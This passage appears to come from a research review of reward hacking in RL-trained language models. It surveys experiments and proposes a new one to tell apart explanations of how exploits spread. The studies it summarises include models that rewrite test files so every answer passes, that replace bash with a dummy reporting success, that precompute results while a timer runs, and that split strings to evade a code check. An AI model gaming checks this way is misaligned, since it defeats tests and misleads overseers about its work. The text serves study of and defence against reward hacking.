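Zhang did this with MBPP, a set of short Python problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. In the main experiment, Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for 400 GRPO steps on 250 problems. The reward came from the original tests (about three per problem) for half of the copies, and from a separate collection of about 105 tests per problem for the rest.

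With the original tests, wrong programs earned rewards about as often at the first step as later in training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per problem to find where the tests were weak. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how often wrong programs later earned rewards on each problem during training. Rewarded errors also did not increase in models of similar size from two other families, and in one they declined.

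This is good evidence for selection, but the selected outputs were mostly ordinary mistakes. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test collection, Zhang confirmed that about 48 per cent were wrong. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different and none looked like a deliberate hack. A bug that happens to pass three tests on one problem gives the policy little to reuse on the next, whereas an object that compares equal to everything can work on many.

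Deliberate exploits can also depend on which exploits the policy already produces when training starts. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy without seeded exploits against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the judge that their seeded policies had exploited in every run on hard problems. The unseeded policy produced only 5 exploit strings in 76,800 outputs, and none became common. The judge had the same weaknesses as in the seeded runs, but training had almost no exploits to reinforce.

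The shortcuts a model starts with can affect the form of its hacks as well as their frequency. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack.

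Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2 per cent of these solutions were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack without this step, now reached a hack rate of 96 per cent. In almost all of its hacks, it rewrote the test so that every answer passed, a trick o4-mini had also used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, left the test file untouched and changed the target to a number it could reach.

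Each model kept to one exploit, although both were available. This is consistent with the models reusing exploits they picked up from demonstrations or early sampling. It is weaker evidence against evaluator modelling, because either exploit earned the full reward, so switching would not have increased it. The models also differed in size, so the demonstrations may not explain the whole difference between them.

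### Exploits that the policy has not practised

Tests with unfamiliar exploits are more informative, because a policy limited to its practised exploits should fail them. EleutherAI's collection has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier shows whether a program really solves the problem. The problem descriptions disguise hints about the flaw as specifications, logs or error messages.

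EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of the unseen ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the verifier in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

The 13 exploit types used in training cannot explain these results on their own. But the models' existing shortcuts went beyond those 13 types, since they could find some of the unseen exploits when asked, even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mostly made them more reliable at those. The few exceptions included replacing real functionality with a mock version, which both models managed only after fine-tuning.

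The results therefore give some support to the idea that models use transferable strategies, especially GPT-OSS, which applied them without being asked. Qwen could find exploits but rarely used them. Evaluator modelling may also have contributed, because the hints gave the models information about each verifier. If EleutherAI repeated the test with hints that pointed to the wrong flaw, a model guided by the hints should try the wrong exploit, while one that relied on general tricks should be less affected.

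EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning for this test because reinforcement learning had produced little hacking in Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In an example run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier missed.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov had more success with two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained these models on a varied set of flawed coding environments without first teaching them about the hacks. In one environment, they tested different problems in different ways so that no single exploit would always work. GPT-OSS still found one that did, by replacing the `bash` program, which the tests relied on, with a dummy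 that always reported success.

The trained models also hacked more in environments that they had not trained on. In one of these, a model could speed up a calculation by taking more processors than it was allowed. The model mostly used a different exploit, doing long calculations in advance and reusing the results while the timer ran. Yudelson and Ivanov had not expected this, but their list of hacks from training includes computing answers before a timer starts, so the model may have been applying a hack from training to a new task.

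In other environments, the models missed exploits that Yudelson and Ivanov considered obvious. In a maze task, a model rarely looked for the file that calculated its reward, though it found and exploited the file whenever it did look. More generally, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, sometimes because they had misunderstood what would earn a reward.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training taught the models specific strategies that transfer to similar tasks, and only a slight preference for using them. The uneven results support this view, and the models' misunderstandings about reward are evidence that they lack an accurate general model of the evaluator. But a small length penalty during training may also have discouraged the models from exploring. Most of the training environments involved software engineering, so the tricks may have suited some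 test environments better than others.

In one attempt, Kimi may also have used more specific knowledge of the evaluator. To get past a check that inspected its code for forbidden features, it wrote "import" and "lib" as separate strings and joined them, which requires some idea of what the check looks for. But this happened only once, and splitting a forbidden word is a common programming trick. Unlike Beigi and colleagues' policy, these agents could also inspect files during an attempt, so they could learn about an evaluator without any weight update.

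### Transfer through shared weights

An exploit can spread to new problems even if the policy has no general strategy. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a wrong answer spread through the weights that the problems share. The effect was larger under GRPO than in the runs described earlier. The share of accepted outputs that were hacks rose by about 66 percentage points when all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, and fell by about 10 points when each had a different one.

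Giving each problem its own copy of the network almost removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer. The experiment gives no evidence that such a small network represents its evaluator.

Li and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why studies of larger models disagree. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment, which each pass the tests for one problem, did not become more common. Rewriting the test file in Countdown-Code works on every problem, and that hack spread rapidly. Li and colleagues have not measured the effect in either setting, so this remains a hypothesis.

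Their results also set a stricter standard for evidence of transfer. If a policy uses the same exploit on a new problem, re-weighting can explain it. Testing the other two accounts requires an exploit that works differently from the ones the policy has practised.

### Changing the task or the answer

Some tests detect shortcuts by making a change that should not affect an honest solution. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An ordinary verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passes. Their isomorphic perturbation test renames every train and car, keeps the properties the same, and checks the same answer again. A list of the original names fails this second check,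 while a real rule still passes.

On 1,000 tasks each, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed only the ordinary check, while GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models that Helff and colleagues believe had no training on automatically checked rewards gave none. This classification is a presumption for the closed models.

The results for GPT-5 mini are more relevant to the three accounts. It gave no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. At low effort it solved only 8 per cent of the hardest tasks, so failing to find a rule was not enough to make it list the trains. The increase came from extra reasoning, with no further training. A search for an answer that will pass explains this better than a simple habit does, but the model may also have fallen back on a familiar shortcut after trying longer to find the rule.

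Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. With the ordinary verifier, the scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250, then separated and ended about 3.5 points apart out of 10. With the renaming verifier as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the verifier's flaw caused the shortcut to spread, but all three accounts predict that. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot show whether a model explicitly represents its shortcut.

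Stress tests of the evaluator have the same limitation. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, change an answer's format while keeping its content, and then change its content while keeping its format. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, their measure of gaming is

G = (drop in score from changing format) / (drop from changing format + drop from changing content).

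In one of their examples, a good summary's score fell by 0.08 when its format changed and by 0.15 when its content changed, so G is about 0.35. The score of a repetitive summary with many headings and bullet points fell by 0.31 when its format changed, but rose by 0.12 when its content changed. G is then about 1.6, outside its intended range of 0 to 1, even though the score clearly depended on the format.

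Akter and colleagues compared their detector with human labels. On 1,200 language-model examples, 74.2 per cent of the cases it flagged were real gaming, and it caught 78.6 per cent of all such cases. On 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and other reinforcement-learning environments, the figures were 78.4 and 81.7 per cent.

That makes the test useful for monitoring, but a high G shows only that the score depends on a feature the policy can exploit. A policy that uses bullet points because training reinforced them would get the same result as one that uses them because it predicts the judge will favour them. To separate these cases, researchers have to change what the policy predicts about the judge before it writes.

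### Changing beliefs about the evaluator

Højmark and colleagues do this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on matched sets of synthetic documents. One set might imply that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set implies the reverse. They then give both copies the same task and measure how far each follows the grader's preference implied by its documents.

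Neither copy earns a reward for following that preference, so reinforcement of the preferred style cannot explain a difference between them. Familiarity with one style is also a less likely explanation, because both sets of documents discuss both styles. This makes the method the closest existing test of evaluator modelling. However, the documents describe the grader's preference, so the method does not test whether the model can find a flaw that nobody has pointed out.

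### An experiment to separate the accounts

A more decisive experiment would combine a change in beliefs with an exploit that is new to the policy. It would compare two policies that started from the same model. One would have learned to hack a flawed harness, as Beigi and colleagues' policy had by step 180. The other would have trained for the same number of steps on gold reward and never hacked. The experiment needs this second policy because an ordinary coding model can also read a description of a harness and notice a flaw.

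To measure exposure, the researchers would first keep every output from training, draw a large new sample from each policy, and group the hacks by how they work. They would run these hacks against the old and new harnesses to see which ones each accepts. They would then choose an exploit that neither policy had produced. If an exploit does not appear in 100,000 outputs, its true rate is below about 0.003 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The list-emptying exploit would be a candidate if the outputs did not contain it.

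The new harness would block every exploit that either policy had produced and leave only the new one open. Without any further training, copies of each policy would then solve the same problems under three conditions:

- **No description.** The prompt contains only the problem.
- **Safe harness.** The prompt explains that the harness calculates the expected answer before it runs the program, from a separate copy of the input.
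- **Flawed harness.** The prompt explains that the harness runs the program first and then calculates the expected answer from the same input.

Neither description would mention a flaw or invite the policy to exploit one. The copies would not see their scores, so any difference between conditions would have to come from the prompt.

| Account | Predicted use of the new exploit before further training |
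|---|---|
| Re-weighting | Near zero without a description, and no more sensitive to the descriptions in the hacking policy than in the policy that never hacked |
| Transferable strategies | More common in the hacking policy if it resembles a practised trick, with little difference between the two descriptions |
| Evaluator modelling | Much more common with the flawed harness than with the safe one, especially in the hacking policy |

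Suppose the hacking policy used the new exploit in 12 per cent of outputs with the flawed-harness description and 1 per cent with the safe one, while the other policy used it in 3 per cent and 1 per cent. The flawed-harness description would then raise the exploit rate by 11 percentage points for the hacking policy and 2 points for the other. Training on the flawed harness would account for the 9-point difference.

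That difference could reflect greater willingness to hack instead of a better understanding of harnesses. The researchers could check this by explicitly asking both policies to find an exploit, as EleutherAI did. If both found it equally often, training had mainly changed the policy's willingness to hack. If neither found it, the exploit was too difficult, and its absence in the main test would be little evidence for or against any of the accounts.

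To test whether the policy uses its internal knowledge of exploits, the researchers could remove PRIME's exploit direction while the flawed-harness description is in the prompt. If the policy does use this knowledge, the new exploit should become much less common while coding accuracy stays about the same. They would also need to remove unrelated directions for comparison, since other interventions have reduced hacking by making a model more persistent.

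Copies without a description could then continue training on the new harness. If training only re-weights shortcuts, the new exploit would spread only after the policy had sampled it by chance. The researchers would record when each copy first used the exploit and question the copy about it throughout. A rise in the probe score before that first use would be much stronger evidence of evaluator modelling than the lead in the leave-one-out branches, because no reward could have directly reinforced the exploit by then. Comparison with the policy that never hacked would show how much of the rise came from ordinary training on the new harness.

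A single new exploit could be unusually similar to the old ones or unusually different from them, so the researchers would need several, ranked by similarity before the test. A policy that relies on transferable strategies should use the less similar exploits less often, while the success of a policy that models the evaluator should depend more on how clearly the description shows what the harness will accept.
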